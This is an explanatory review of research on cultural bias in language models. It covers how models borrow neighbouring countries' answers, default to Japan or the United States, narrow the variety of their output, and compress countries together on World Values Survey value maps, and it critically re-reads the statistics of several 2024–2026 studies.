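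The numbers in this example are invented. Country A is poorly documented, country B is its large neighbour, and country C is a well-documented country on another continent. The model answers 100 questions about A and the same 100 about B.

| Question about | Own country's answer | A's answer | B's answer | C's answer | No match or refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | – | 12 | 4 | 29 |
| B | 80 | 3 | – | 4 | 13 |

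Twelve answers to questions about A fit B instead, while only three answers to questions about B fit A. C's column, included to check for a general default, has only four answers in each row.

Both the 12 and the 3 are too high, because some of these answers are true of both countries. If people in A accept 4 of the 12 answers as true of their own country, and people in B accept 1 of the 3, the counts fall to 8 and 2. Dropping every question on which the two countries' lists overlap would be quicker but less thorough.

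Other matches are coincidences. "Football" or "rice" may match B's list whatever country the question names. To estimate this background, the researcher can ask about countries that have no ties to B but that the model knows about as poorly as A, and count how often the wrong answers happen to be B's. Say this occurs three times in 100. In the other direction, wrong answers about countries that the model knows as well as B match A's list once in 100. Then:

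net borrowing = matches − shared answers − background

A answered as B: 12 − 4 − 3 = 5

B answered as A: 3 − 1 − 1 = 1

The model still gave B's answers for A more often than the reverse, but five against one could easily be luck with only 100 questions per country. The model also made about twice as many mistakes about A (41 against 19, counting the shared answers as correct), so it had more chances to borrow. It borrowed in 12% of its mistakes about A and 5% of its mistakes about B. A convincing result would need several hundred questions for each country, and preferably several pairs of countries.

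Multiple-choice questions make part of this easier, because a model guessing among three wrong options should pick each a third of the time. Any excess for one option measures the model's bias toward it, though answers shared between countries remain a problem.

### Other countries' answers as wrong options

Yu and colleagues used this design in the second version of *Entangled in Representations*. They took questions about 14 countries and regions from BLEnD and followed its multiple-choice format, with other places' answers as the three wrong options. However, they chose those places by language resources or by region. They call these options "hard negatives" because a model can't rule them out as implausible.

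They built two sets of questions. The resource set has 5,050 questions, and the wrong options in each come from three countries, one at each of three levels of language resources. A preference for the high-resource country's answer would suggest that well-documented cultures dominate. The region set has 3,776 questions, each with one wrong option from the same region as the country in the question and two from elsewhere. A preference for the regional option would suggest confusion with a neighbour.

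The test covered three open models from 2024, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In the table, the "suspected" option is the high-resource answer in the resource set and the regional answer in the region set. All figures are percentages of questions.

| Model and set | Correct | Suspected option | Each other wrong option | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, resource | 43 | 19 | 18 | 2 |
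| Llama 3.1, region | 43 | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Aya Expanse, resource | 38 | 18 | 16 | 11 |
| Aya Expanse, region | 35 | 19 | 17 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5, resource | 44 | 20 | 16 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5, region | 44 | 20 | 16 | 5 |

The suspected option leads in every row, but only by one to four percentage points. All six differences are statistically significant, but with thousands of questions even a small effect can be. Guessing would give the suspected option 33% of the wrong choices, and it received roughly 35 to 38%. Most of these models' errors therefore have nothing to do with the pull that the test is designed to detect.

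Shared answers could account for much of what remains. Neighbouring countries share customs, so a neighbour's answer is more likely than a distant country's to also be true of the country in the question, and Yu and colleagues describe no check for this. Suppose this happens in four more questions per hundred for neighbours than for distant countries, and that a model picks at random when two options are true. The model would then choose the neighbour's answer two extra times per hundred questions, which is the entire difference for Llama 3.1 and Aya Expanse in the region set.

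The style of the questions makes such overlaps more likely. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) criticises BLEnD because its questions tend to call for generics, statements like "Greeks eat dinner late" that are true despite many exceptions. Several generics about the same country's dinners can be true at once, even if only one was the most popular answer.

However, the way Yu and colleagues grouped the countries may have hidden some real absorption. They graded countries by language, which puts Algeria and Iran in the high-resource group with China, Mexico, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States, so the "dominant" answer to a question about Ethiopia may be Algerian. The regions are just as coarse. South Asia consists of Assam and Indonesia, and the only possible neighbours for Ethiopia are Algeria and Northern Nigeria. Azerbaijan is paired with Iran,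 which is reasonable, but Russia and Türkiye are not in the data. Yu and colleagues also left out North Korea to save computation, so they could not compare it with South Korea, one of the pairs where borrowing seemed most likely.

### Are less-documented countries less affected?

Yu and colleagues reach the surprising conclusion that low-resource countries are less susceptible to cultural bias. They base this on the test's finding of a significant preference for the suspected option among middle-resource countries but not among low-resource ones. In their figures below, each cell gives the percentage for the suspected option and then for each other wrong option, and an asterisk marks a significant difference.

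| Countries and set | Llama 3.1 | Aya Expanse | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle-resource, resource set | 19, 18 | 17, 16 | 19, 17 |
| Middle-resource, region set | 21, 16* | 20, 15* | 19, 15* |
| Low-resource, resource set | 21, 19 | 20, 19 | 21, 17* |
| Low-resource, region set | 19, 21 | 19, 19 | 21, 18* |

The claim doesn't match the figures. For low-resource countries, Qwen2.5's preference is significant in both sets (*p* = 0.02 and 0.03). For middle-resource countries, no model shows a significant preference in the resource set. The results support a weaker claim, that in the region set two of the three models favoured the regional answer for middle-resource countries but not for low-resource ones.

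Yu and colleagues also make a mistake in reasoning when they take their test as confirmation that the bias is lower for low-resource countries. They tested whether models choose the suspected option more often for these countries than for the others and found no significant increase, but that is not evidence of a decrease. In the resource set, all three models chose the suspected option slightly more often for low-resource countries than for middle-resource ones, and for Aya Expanse the increase only just missed significance (*p* = 0.055). The increase probably reflects more mistakes rather than a stronger pull toward that option, since the suspected option's share of the wrong choices is between 34 and 38% in both groups.

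The largest gaps in the test, at four to five points, are for middle-resource countries in the region set. This group contains only Greece, Indonesia and South Korea. South Korea is the only one of the three whose regional option always comes from a close neighbour, China, so it would be useful to know how much of the effect is due to South Korea alone.

### What the errors of newer systems look like

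The multiple-choice options in SemEval-2026 Task 7, a competition on BLEnD questions, also represent different countries. To deal with shared answers, the organisers, Ousidhoum and colleagues, had local annotators check that only one option was right and flag the question for removal if more than one was. This makes the data well suited to a directional table, since local people have already rejected the wrong options.

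Yam and Yam (2026), whose system came fourth in the multiple-choice track, analysed its 5,241 wrong choices, about 11% of the total. A globally famous brand had displaced the local answer in only 2.5% of these errors. Nearly all of those cases came from one question, about the most popular sports team, in four low-resource cultures. The system made errors most often on questions about family and work life (21.0% and 20.5%), which Yam and Yam consider thinly represented topics. They conclude that the main cause is sparse knowledge, not an ideological lean.

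This is fairly good evidence against a global default as the usual source of errors. It is less informative about absorption by a neighbour, because an Egyptian dish in an answer about Morocco isn't a global brand. The system's prompt may also have affected the result, because according to Ousidhoum and colleagues it included instructions to prefer ordinary present-day behaviour and disregard exaggerated stereotypes. Another team in the competition reported overgeneralisations about Japan, which seem more like narrowing than absorption.

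In *SEA-NLI*, Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026) also blame missing knowledge, this time about Southeast Asia. They gave 17 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. For example, saying that Dan bought a bedding item contradicts saying that he bought a Golden Pillow from a Thai fruit stall, because Golden Pillow is a variety of durian. Every pair existed in English and in a language of the region. If a model failed in both languages, the team counted the failure as a gap in cultural knowledge. Such failures made up 8 to 26% of cases depending on the model, and about 9 to 11% for the strongest models.

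A model can fail in both languages for other reasons, though. When Chomphooyod and colleagues gave Gemma 3, an open model from Google, a cultural prompt and a summary of the topic, its score on the harder questions in regional languages rose only from 76.9 to 77.6. If missing facts were the main difficulty, the score would probably have risen more. The test also allows only three replies, so it can't show whether a model replaced a Thai custom with a Vietnamese one, an American one or nothing in particular.

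### Guessing a country from a name

Some studies instead give the model an item and ask it to name the country. The errors can still go into a directional table, although they are not quite absorption as defined here, since the question doesn't name country A.

Inoshita (2026), in *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names*, gave GPT-4.1-mini 7,534 personal names in Latin script and a list of 99 nationalities. It identified 75.7% correctly. The most frequent confusions were:

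| Actual nationality | Guess | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| English | British | 67 |
| Tamil | Indian | 60 |
| Welsh | British | 46 |
| Uruguayan | Argentine | 29 |
| Belarusian | Russian | 25 |
| Cuban | Mexican | 24 |
| Jamaican | American | 24 |
| Taiwanese | Chinese | 22 |
| Australian | American | 22 |
| Paraguayan | Argentine | 22 |

Each nationality had at most about 80 names, which means GPT-4.1-mini mistook more than a third of the Uruguayans for Argentines. Some of the other "errors" come from the labels, since Welsh people are British and many Tamils are Indian. But all of the top ten confusions are towards the larger or more prominent group.

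XLM-RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model that Inoshita trained on names from the same dataset, provides a useful contrast. It mistook 20 Austrians for Germans and 20 Germans for Austrians, which is what plain confusion looks like in a directional table. (It also had one-way errors, such as taking Peruvians for Mexicans.)

GPT-4.1-mini's one-way errors can be explained without cultural flattening, however. If a name is equally common in Uruguay and Argentina, a person with that name is more likely to be Argentine, because Argentina has many more people. Guessing Argentina loses points only because Inoshita's test contains similar numbers of names from each country. A question that names Uruguay already gives the model the country, so the results on names can't simply be carried over to questions about customs.

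In one of the individual cases Inoshita lists, GPT-4.1-mini labelled Francis Zé, who is Cameroonian, as French, while XLM-RoBERTa got the nationality right. Inoshita suggests that the larger model picked up a French-language pattern but did not account for French-speaking Africa. GPT-4.1-mini also labelled Santokh Singh Matharu, who is Kenyan, as Indian and José Manuel Hernández, who is Guatemalan, as Mexican. The Cameroonian case is an example of someone from a former colony being assigned to its coloniser, but it is only one name, which Inoshita chose as an illustration.

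In Inoshita's tests, GPT-4.1-mini made far fewer mistakes than XLM-RoBERTa, but its wrong guesses were only slightly more likely to be in the right region (43%, or 788 of 1,831, against 41%). Inoshita argues that large language models make "near-miss" errors, and reports that GPT-4.1-mini found the right region in 86.2% of cases even when it got the nationality wrong, but that figure includes the names it got right. A follow-up, *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (Inoshita, 2026), had a model recall famous people with similar names and vote on their nationalities. This raised accuracy to 81.7%, but Tamil names labelled as Indian and Welsh names labelled as British remained among the most common confusions.

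### Guessing a country from a picture

Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *World in a Frame*, showed pictures of 247 foods from 30 countries to ten models that can process images, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked the models to name each food and the country most closely associated with it. For single dishes on a white background, wrong guesses about the country tended to stay on the same continent and to favour well-documented countries. The models often assigned African and Asian dishes to India or China, and European and North American ones to the United States.

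When a model labels an African dish as Indian, the error looks more like a default than confusion between neighbouring countries. Each model seems to have a few countries to which it assigns unfamiliar food. Kim and colleagues show this pattern in a heatmap but don't state how often each confusion occurs, so its strength is difficult to judge.

They then added a second dish, a street or a landmark from another country to the picture. On average, 15% of the predictions switched to the country of the added element and another 12% to a different country on its continent. Backgrounds had a stronger effect than other dishes, and they made the guesses cluster around countries such as Mexico and Japan instead of those the models usually favoured. The country a model wrongly names can therefore depend on what else is in the picture, and it need not be the best-documented one. Gemini was more accurate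 than GPT-5 but switched to the added country more often.

### Portugal and Brazil

The former colony can also be the dominant country. *P3B3* (2026), a set of 74 conversations for testing which variety of Portuguese models use, describes models as tending to write Brazilian Portuguese even when the context suggests Portugal. A user in Lisbon who asks about an *autocarro* (bus) might get a reply that uses the Brazilian word, *ônibus*. *ALBA* (2026), a test of European Portuguese, likewise describes Brazilian influence as difficult to avoid even when the input is in the European variety.

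Both papers attribute this to there being more Brazilian text, which fits CulturaX, where Brazil dominates the cultural texts in Portuguese. If colonial history or national wealth were decisive, one would expect Portugal to dominate. This slightly favours the scarcity account over the idea that models simply lean towards the former imperial powers.

This is evidence about language, though, and a model could use the Brazilian word *ônibus* while describing Lisbon's buses accurately. A hint in the context is also a weaker cue than a country's name. When the question gives no location, as in *Location Not Found* (2026), models tend to favour the more populous of the countries that share a language. The Portuguese results may show that default persisting despite the hint.

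### From small models to current ones

The hard-negative test is the only one of these studies that names a country, offers other countries' answers and reports how often models chose the suspected country's answer. It covers only small models from 2024, which answered 35 to 44% of the questions correctly. GPT-4.1, a much stronger model from 2025, averaged 92.7% on the new multiple-choice questions in the 2026 competition, including 84.9% for Morocco and 99.2% for Bulgaria. The scores aren't directly comparable, because the countries differ and the competition's organisers checked the options more carefully, but the gap probably reflects mostly a real difference between the models. GPT-4.1 made about seven errors per hundred questions, so it can't be choosing any one neighbouring country's answer very often when the correct answer is among the options.

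A model has more room for error when it must produce the answer itself. On the new short-answer questions, GPT-4.1 averaged 59.5%. Some of the missing 40 points come from errors in the automatic scoring. When one team had people judge its system's answers in Persian, the score rose by 18 points. Even so, short-answer questions are now a better test for absorption than multiple-choice questions, almost all of which strong models answer correctly.

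The total number of borrowed answers has almost certainly fallen as models have improved, but it is less clear whether they make up a smaller share of the remaining errors. In Inoshita's test of names, GPT-4.1-mini was far more accurate than XLM-RoBERTa, yet almost the same share of each model's errors fell within the right region. *MSQA* reports that the mix of error types stays stable across models while the number of errors varies. If that holds for absorption, a current model would borrow from the same neighbours as an older one, but less often. Neither result measures borrowing directly, so testing this would require a directional table for a 2026 model, covering pairs such as North and South Korea.

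## Which countries and customs models choose when left free

Some questions name a country, such as Azerbaijan, but many leave the model to pick one, or at least to pick customs that belong to one. Several teams have deliberately left this choice open and counted what models chose.

### Thanksgiving in Chinese

Early results suggested that models default to the culture of the English-speaking world. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving*, asked ChatGPT in 11 languages to list ten items in categories such as public holidays, songs, films and mountains. Each item earned a point if it belonged to the culture of the language used in the request. The English lists averaged 7.3 points out of ten, and the lists in other languages averaged only 1.4. When asked in Chinese for public holidays, ChatGPT included Thanksgiving, Halloween and St Patrick's Day.

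GPT-4 did slightly worse in the other languages, scoring 1.2, while an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, scored 3.1. Wang and colleagues suspected that the newer models had gone through more safety training, most of it in English. ERNIE, a model trained on both Chinese and English text, scored 7.6 in Chinese, compared with 1.8 for GPT-4.

This is a default rather than absorption, because the request didn't mention China. Scores for concrete things like holidays also rose considerably once the prompt identified the culture. ChatGPT could apparently produce plenty of suitable items but hadn't done so when the prompt left the culture open.

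### Japan ahead of the United States

Newer models behave differently, at least when they have to choose a single place. For *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) wrote 1,320 open questions on 66 subjects, from table manners to commodity markets, and put them to eight models in 24 languages. A typical question was what values shape family life "in region/place", followed by the instruction "Be brief. Choose yourself the place." GPT-4o mini then listed up to five places mentioned in each answer. The researchers checked 264 of these judgments by hand and found 98% of them correct.

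Models mostly chose a country where the language of the prompt is official, so a question in Greek usually got an answer about Greece. The table gives the share of these "own-country" answers and then the number of times each model mentioned Japan and the United States, excluding prompts in those countries' languages.

| Model | Own country (%) | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66 | 2,701 | 1,074 |
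| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69 | 2,104 | 1,006 |
| Qwen3-Next | 71 | 1,861 | 483 |
| Magistral Small | 73 | 1,754 | 1,254 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 65 | 1,601 | 1,200 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64 | 1,493 | 1,493 |
| Command R | 43 | 936 | 2,064 |
| GPT-4o mini | 78 | 811 | 944 |

Japan leads outright in five models and ties with the United States in a sixth, which is probably why the paper's text gives both numbers. India and China follow far behind. The ranking also varies by subject, with the United States first on geography and the economy, and Japan falling to third or fourth on politics and history.

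"Obsessed" is a strong word for how often the models chose Japan. Japan came up in about 5% of cases when the Japanese prompts were left out, and more than half of those mentions came from four languages: English, Chinese, Russian and Korean. In English, the models named Japan in about 27% of answers and the United States in 19%. But in 11 of the other languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Azerbaijani, they named the United States more often than Japan.

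Models mentioned other countries least when prompted in small languages, the opposite of what one would expect if thinly documented cultures simply gave way to dominant ones. Own-country answers made up 83% of the total in Assamese and 79% in Sundanese, but 36% in Russian and 31% in English. The number of different countries that models mentioned also rose with a language's share of Common Crawl (a rank correlation of 0.84). In Hausa, the number was low partly because models gave no usable answer to 31% of the prompts.

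The own-country category also groups together countries that share a language, which hides the models' choices between them. Brazil received 80% of the own-country mentions in Portuguese, and Egypt received 22% of those in Arabic. If an Algerian asks in Arabic about street food and the answer describes Cairo, it still counts as an answer about their own country. Mexico came up in 27% of the Spanish answers, twice its share of the Spanish cultural texts that Sahu and colleagues tagged in CulturaX. These models may not have been trained on CulturaX, but the gap suggests that a model's choices don't simply follow the amount of text.

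### Other prompts, other favourites

Japan loses its lead when models are asked a different kind of question. In *Scaling Cultural Resources for Improving Generative Models*, Stepanyan, Verma and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o vague requests, such as one for dishes to recommend to a friend who is a chef. They compared the answers with a catalogue of foods, festivals, landmarks, athletes and other items from 29 countries. Averaged over seven topics, American items appeared in 63% of Gemini's answers and 53% of GPT-4o's. Japanese items appeared in 15% and 22%, well behind those from India, China and Argentina. Indonesia, Nigeria and Armenia were below 10% in both models, but so was South Korea, a well-known country.

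Sport accounts for much of the American lead in Gemini's answers. American items appeared in 96% of its answers about athletes and 88% of those about teams, but in none of those about clothing. Each topic had only five prompts, so one oddly worded prompt could change these figures substantially.

Models favour yet another country when they choose from a fixed list. In *DiSCo* (2026), six models chose among 12 cultures without any information about the user. They picked the United Kingdom 18.2% of the time and the United States 17.0%, about twice the 8.3% expected by chance.

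These results are compatible. A list of ten dishes can cover ten countries, and the United States will usually be one of them. When models are asked for one place to illustrate a point about culture, they may choose Japan because they treat it as a good example of a culture and the United States as the ordinary setting. That is only a guess, but it would explain why the same kind of model can default to Japan in one task and the United States in another.

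The counting method also makes some difference. When scoring, *Location Not Found* separates answers a model offers as correct from those it mentions only for comparison ("unlike in the US"). The judge in the Japan study listed the places an answer referred to, so a passing comparison could have added to the American total.

Chang, Qu and Li (2026), in *Metaphors We Compute By*, looked for a default in ideas instead of place names. They had Gemini 3 Flash complete sentences such as "Death is like ...", 20 times for each of five countries and 20 times with no country named, and measured how similar the metaphors were in meaning. When no country was named, the metaphors for death were closer to the American ones than to the Chinese, Indian or Brazilian ones. For family, there was no reliable difference. The default metaphors were not reliably closer to the American ones than to the Japanese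 ones for any of the five concepts, and for success they were closer to the Japanese ones. Chang and colleagues call this "Western defaultism", but the term fits only part of their results.

### When in training the preference appears

To find out where the preference for Japan comes from, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared models before and after the later training stages. They tested eight base models, which have been through pretraining only, and their finished versions on the English questions. The models came from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families.

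On average, the base models mentioned Japan 148 times and the finished models 341 times, while American mentions rose from 299 to 343. The team describes a sharp increase for both countries, but the base models left an average of 243 questions without a usable answer, compared with 13 for the finished models. As a share of answered questions, Japan rose from about 14% to 26%, while the United States fell slightly, from 28% to 26%.

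The OLMo models allow a closer look because their developer also publishes the version from right after supervised fine-tuning. The next table uses the same correction, so each figure is the number of mentions as a percentage of the questions the version answered.

| Model | Japan: base, fine-tuned, final | United States: base, fine-tuned, final |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 5, 32, 37 | 26, 17, 13 |
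| Olmo 3 7B Think | 5, 37, 34 | 26, 17, 26 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 5, 12, 13 | 8, 49, 45 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 5, 28, 17 | 19, 30, 29 |

In all four models, Japan's share more than doubles during supervised fine-tuning. The United States gains only in the two OLMo 2 models, and in the smaller one it accounts for almost half of the answers. The last stage of training changes the shares again but doesn't restore the original balance.

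Fine-tuning doesn't push every model towards the same countries. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues conclude that it homogenises even non-Western models, such as Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. But after fine-tuning, mentions of China rose in all three Qwen models, from 32 to 310 in the smallest, and fell in the five American and French models. Alibaba's fine-tuning seems to have added a preference for China to the one for Japan.

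These results are hard to explain by the amount of pretraining text alone. The base models' choices roughly match the English web, with the United States first and Japan and India level behind it. Japan's share then rises steeply during fine-tuning, although the pretraining text has not changed. The fine-tuning examples may mention Japan often. Or they may teach the model to give confident, uncontroversial answers, which would concentrate its choices on a few countries it already associated with culture. Counting how often each country appears in the fine-tuning data would test the first possibility, and Sahu and colleagues' tags would allow this for some datasets.

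Part of the jump could also come from how the team asked the questions. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the team first gave them a few worked examples, including answers about two other countries. When the team gave the finished OLMo models the same examples, the numbers shifted, but Japan and the United States still stood out. The comparison covers only English.

Scarce text could still lead to absorption, since fine-tuning could change how often a model picks Japan without changing what it has learned about Mongolia.

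### Measuring narrowing

A prompt can name the country and still leave the model a lot of freedom. Thousands of names would suit an Indian child in a story, and narrowing occurs if the same few keep coming back. Researchers often measure this with entropy, which expresses in bits how evenly a set of choices is spread over the options:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the share of each option. If a model names four Mongolian dishes equally often, the entropy is 2 bits. If it names one dish 85% of the time and the others 5% each, the entropy is about 0.85 bits. If it always names the same dish, the entropy is 0. All four dishes may be authentic in every case, so entropy measures variety, not accuracy.

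Entropy can also fall when models mention more countries. Across the eight pairs of models in the Japan study, the average number of countries mentioned rose from 116 to 149 after fine-tuning. But entropy, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.73 to 0.65, because most of the additional countries came up only rarely. It fell in seven of the eight pairs and rose slightly for Gemma 2 9B.

In *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?*, Suchdev and Lovato (2026) used entropy to study how models adapt maths problems for local pupils. They asked Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to act as primary school teachers and adapt 60 English problems. The versions for India were in Hindi, Bengali and Punjabi, those for Pakistan in Sindhi and Urdu, and those for Italy in Sicilian and standard Italian. The researchers then tracked 6,489 details, such as names, foods and currencies, from the English version to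 the adapted one.

Variety fell in all 21 combinations of language and model, by between 0.062 bits (Sicilian with Gemini) and 0.296 bits (Hindi with Gemini). In 19 of them, the fall was larger than the margin of error. Even the largest fall is modest, equivalent to going from 100 equally common options to about 81. But these figures are averages across categories, most of which hardly changed. The entropy of personal names fell by 2.64 bits, equivalent to going from 60 equally common names to about ten.

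Italian and Sicilian lost the least variety, and Urdu and Sindhi lost the most. There is very little text in Sicilian, so if the language itself were the problem, Sicilian should have lost much more variety than Italian. The country seems to matter more than the language here.

The variety of money terms fell by about 0.9 bits in Urdu and Sindhi, which is harmless if different ways of writing dollars all became rupees. The study's method may also have exaggerated the loss. Suchdev and Lovato compared the adaptations with English problems picked for their cultural richness, and they translated the results back into English with Google Translate, which can turn two local words into one. They didn't ask human teachers to adapt the same problems, and teachers might well reuse ten names too.

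The metaphors that Chang and colleagues collected show that a model's answers can be right about a culture but still narrow. For India, 17 of the 20 metaphors for death described a clay pot that breaks, so that the air inside rejoins the sky. The image comes from Advaita Vedanta, a school of Hindu philosophy. Most of the Chinese metaphors described a fallen leaf returning to its roots, which is an old Chinese idiom. The Indian metaphors for success were more varied, ranging from stepwells to hand-woven cloth and musical training.

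The evidence is mixed on whether a shortage of text causes narrowing. In *CULTURE-GEN*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) counted the different foods, clothes, songs and so on that three models produced for 110 countries and regions. Mistral 7B produced a greater variety of foods for countries that appeared more often alongside food words in a large public corpus (a rank correlation of 0.33). There was no such relation for GPT-4 and Llama 2, and on several other topics more text went with less variety. The corpus was not the training data of any of these models, so the test is weak evidence either way.

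### Places that models leave out

Qadri, Davani and colleagues (2025), in *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models*, distinguish two ways a culture can disappear: omission, where a model never mentions it, and simplification, where the model mentions it but shows only one side. Simplification is close to what this reference calls narrowing.

To study omission, researchers asked PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, which city to visit for art, history, museums, a spiritual journey and other purposes. Eight of the world's 22 sub-regions never came up in 280 answers: Western, Eastern and Central Africa, Central Asia, the Caribbean, Melanesia, Micronesia and Polynesia. Southern Europe appeared in 49% of the answers. The range of cities could be narrow even in popular regions. Every recommendation in Northern Europe was London, and 94% of those in Western Europe were Paris, whereas the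 few answers about Northern Africa covered five cities.

To study simplification, they collected 2,500 descriptions of 50 cities from PaLM, an earlier model, and had raters mark the themes. Eight of the ten cities whose descriptions had the most cultural content were in the West, and nine of the ten with the least were in Africa or Asia. Descriptions of African cities were also more likely than others to discuss the economy. The raters all came from India and may not have recognised every cultural reference, but that alone seems unlikely to explain the pattern.

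Both models are long out of date, and some omission is unavoidable when the user asks for one city. The more recent counts by Stepanyan and colleagues suggest the problem persists but is milder. GPT-4o mentioned Ghana in 64% of its answers about festivals, but in none of its answers about food, landmarks or sport.

*CULTURE-GEN* reports a subtler kind of simplification. When asked what a neighbour of a given nationality was wearing, GPT-4 included the word "traditional" or the name of the culture in nearly all its answers for African and Asian countries, but much less often for English-speaking countries.

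### Portraits that local people would draw differently

To judge whether a description of a country is too narrow, it helps to ask residents what it should contain. *Cultural Authenticity* (MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues, 2026) used a survey in which people in nine countries said in their own words what mattered most in their culture. A model sorted the replies into 11 categories, such as food, customs and architecture, plus "other". The team then collected 425 descriptions of each country from each of three models and calculated how prominent each category was.

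GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku matched residents' priorities less well for countries culturally further from the United States. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no clear trend. These results are suggestive at best, because they cover only nine countries, all fairly well documented and none in Africa.

The three models made almost identical errors, with correlations of about 0.97. MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues take this as a sign of a shared bias in training, but their method would produce much of the similarity even without one. Residents wrote short replies, and on average 45% of the labels went to architecture and physical spaces. The models wrote long descriptions that touched on nearly everything, and a single mention was enough for a category to count fully. Any long description therefore gives each category a similar weight, perhaps 9%, which is far below the residents' 45% for architecture.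 As a result, the three models could have nearly the same errors even if they differed a great deal in emphasis.

If anything, the models' portraits were too even, covering everything as an encyclopedia entry would without showing what residents care about most. This is almost the opposite of narrowing, and it suggests that a model can narrow its choice of names or metaphors while still covering every topic in a general description.

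### Bangladeshi money in Indian classrooms

The maths study also contains two cases that look like absorption, because the prompt named a country and the result included something foreign. In Urdu and Sindhi, models kept the egg hunt from the English problem but moved it from Easter to Eid, although egg hunts are not an Eid custom in Pakistan. This is a translation error, and it is little evidence of what the models associate with Eid in Pakistan.

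The other case, in Bengali, is stronger. The prompt specified pupils in India, yet the models used the taka, the currency of Bangladesh, in 77 of 101 places. In one problem, they replaced a Western song with "Amar Sonar Bangla", the national anthem of Bangladesh. This fits the definition of absorption, but the direction is unexpected because India is by far the better documented country. Bengali is the national language of Bangladesh and only one of many languages in India, so Bangladesh may well be the dominant country within Bengali text.

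When prompted in Hindi, however, the models used rupees every time. The information about India was still in the models, but the language of the prompt had affected their answers more than the name of the country had.

Studies that name no country in the prompt can't show whether a model describes one country through another, because a model that sets a family story in Japan may still be able to describe Mongolia in detail. Measures of variety can't show this either, since a model that repeatedly uses a clay pot to describe India is still using an Indian image.

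## Whether models place countries closer together than surveys do

A model that correctly describes what people eat in two countries may still attribute the same opinions to both. Opinions are harder to check than food because people within a country disagree about religion or divorce, so researchers usually compare models' answers with the results of large surveys. They most often use the World Values Survey, which the political scientist Ronald Inglehart began in 1981 as an extension of the European Values Study. It now covers more than 120 societies, according to *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs* (2025). Every few years, interviewers ask a new sample of people in each country many of the same questions.

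### From answers to a map

Researchers often reduce the answers to two axes devised by Inglehart and Christian Welzel. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values and combines answers about God, abortion, national pride, respect for authority and the qualities children should learn. The other runs from survival to self-expression values. It combines answers about happiness, trust in other people, willingness to sign petitions, acceptance of homosexuality, and whether people rank free speech and a say in government above order and stable prices.

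Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, used these axes to compare four models with survey results from 40 countries. To combine questions with different scales, they subtracted the average of all respondents from each country's average and divided by the standard deviation. For example, respondents rate how justifiable homosexuality is from 1 to 10, with an overall average of 3.58 and a standard deviation of 3.21. A country whose average is 5.2 therefore gets a score of (5.2 − 3.58) / 3.21, or about 0.5. The mean of a country's scores on the five self-expression questions is its coordinate on that axis. Most countries lie between −0.7 and 0.7 on each axis.

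The team asked the models the same questions, having them estimate what share of adults in a named country would choose each option. It repeated every question ten times, averaged the estimates and turned them into coordinates in the same way.

### In the wrong place or too close together

A model's map can be wrong in two ways that are easy to confuse. It can put countries in the wrong place, which is bias, or it can put them too close together, which is compression. Only compression is flattening. In this invented example, three models place three countries on one axis:

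| | Survey | Biased model | Compressed model | Confused model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| Country B | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Country C | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| Average error | – | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.53 |
| Standard deviation | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Spread ratio | – | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |

The biased model shifts every country by the same amount, so the distances between countries stay correct. The compressed model gets the overall average right but makes the countries nearly identical. Its average error is still smaller than the biased model's, so a study that reports only the distance between model and survey can't show which problem a model has.

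Daryani and colleagues measure compression with a spread ratio:

spread ratio = standard deviation of the model's country coordinates / standard deviation of the survey's

A ratio of 1 means the model spreads countries out as widely as the survey does, and a lower ratio means it places them closer together. A model can have a ratio of 1 and still place countries wrongly, as the confused model does when it swaps countries A and C. The ratio is also a poor test of whether a model has absorbed a single country, because moving one country out of 40 from 0.3 to the average would lower the ratio by only about 0.01.

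### The values models express by default

The best-known early study, *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2024), measured bias by having five OpenAI models answer the map's ten questions as "an average human being". All five were near English-speaking and Protestant European countries on the map. In a version of the map with a larger scale, GPT-4o was 0.20 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan.

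GPT-4o's answers were close to Finland's by default, but this doesn't show that the model could represent Finland well. When Tao and colleagues prompted it to answer as someone from Finland, the distance grew to 2.43, although naming the country reduced the distance in most other cases.

The default seems to have shifted since then. Daryani and colleagues also asked their four models about "a population of adults" with no country given. The answers were close to those they gave for Uruguay and, for three of the models, the United States. Germany, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia and New Zealand were in the sample, but none was among the five closest countries for any model. The comparison with the older study is rough, since the prompts and the selection of countries differ. Some tilt towards self-expression values remains. Even when the country was named, three of the four models placed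 countries too high on that axis, by 0.04 to 0.12 on average.

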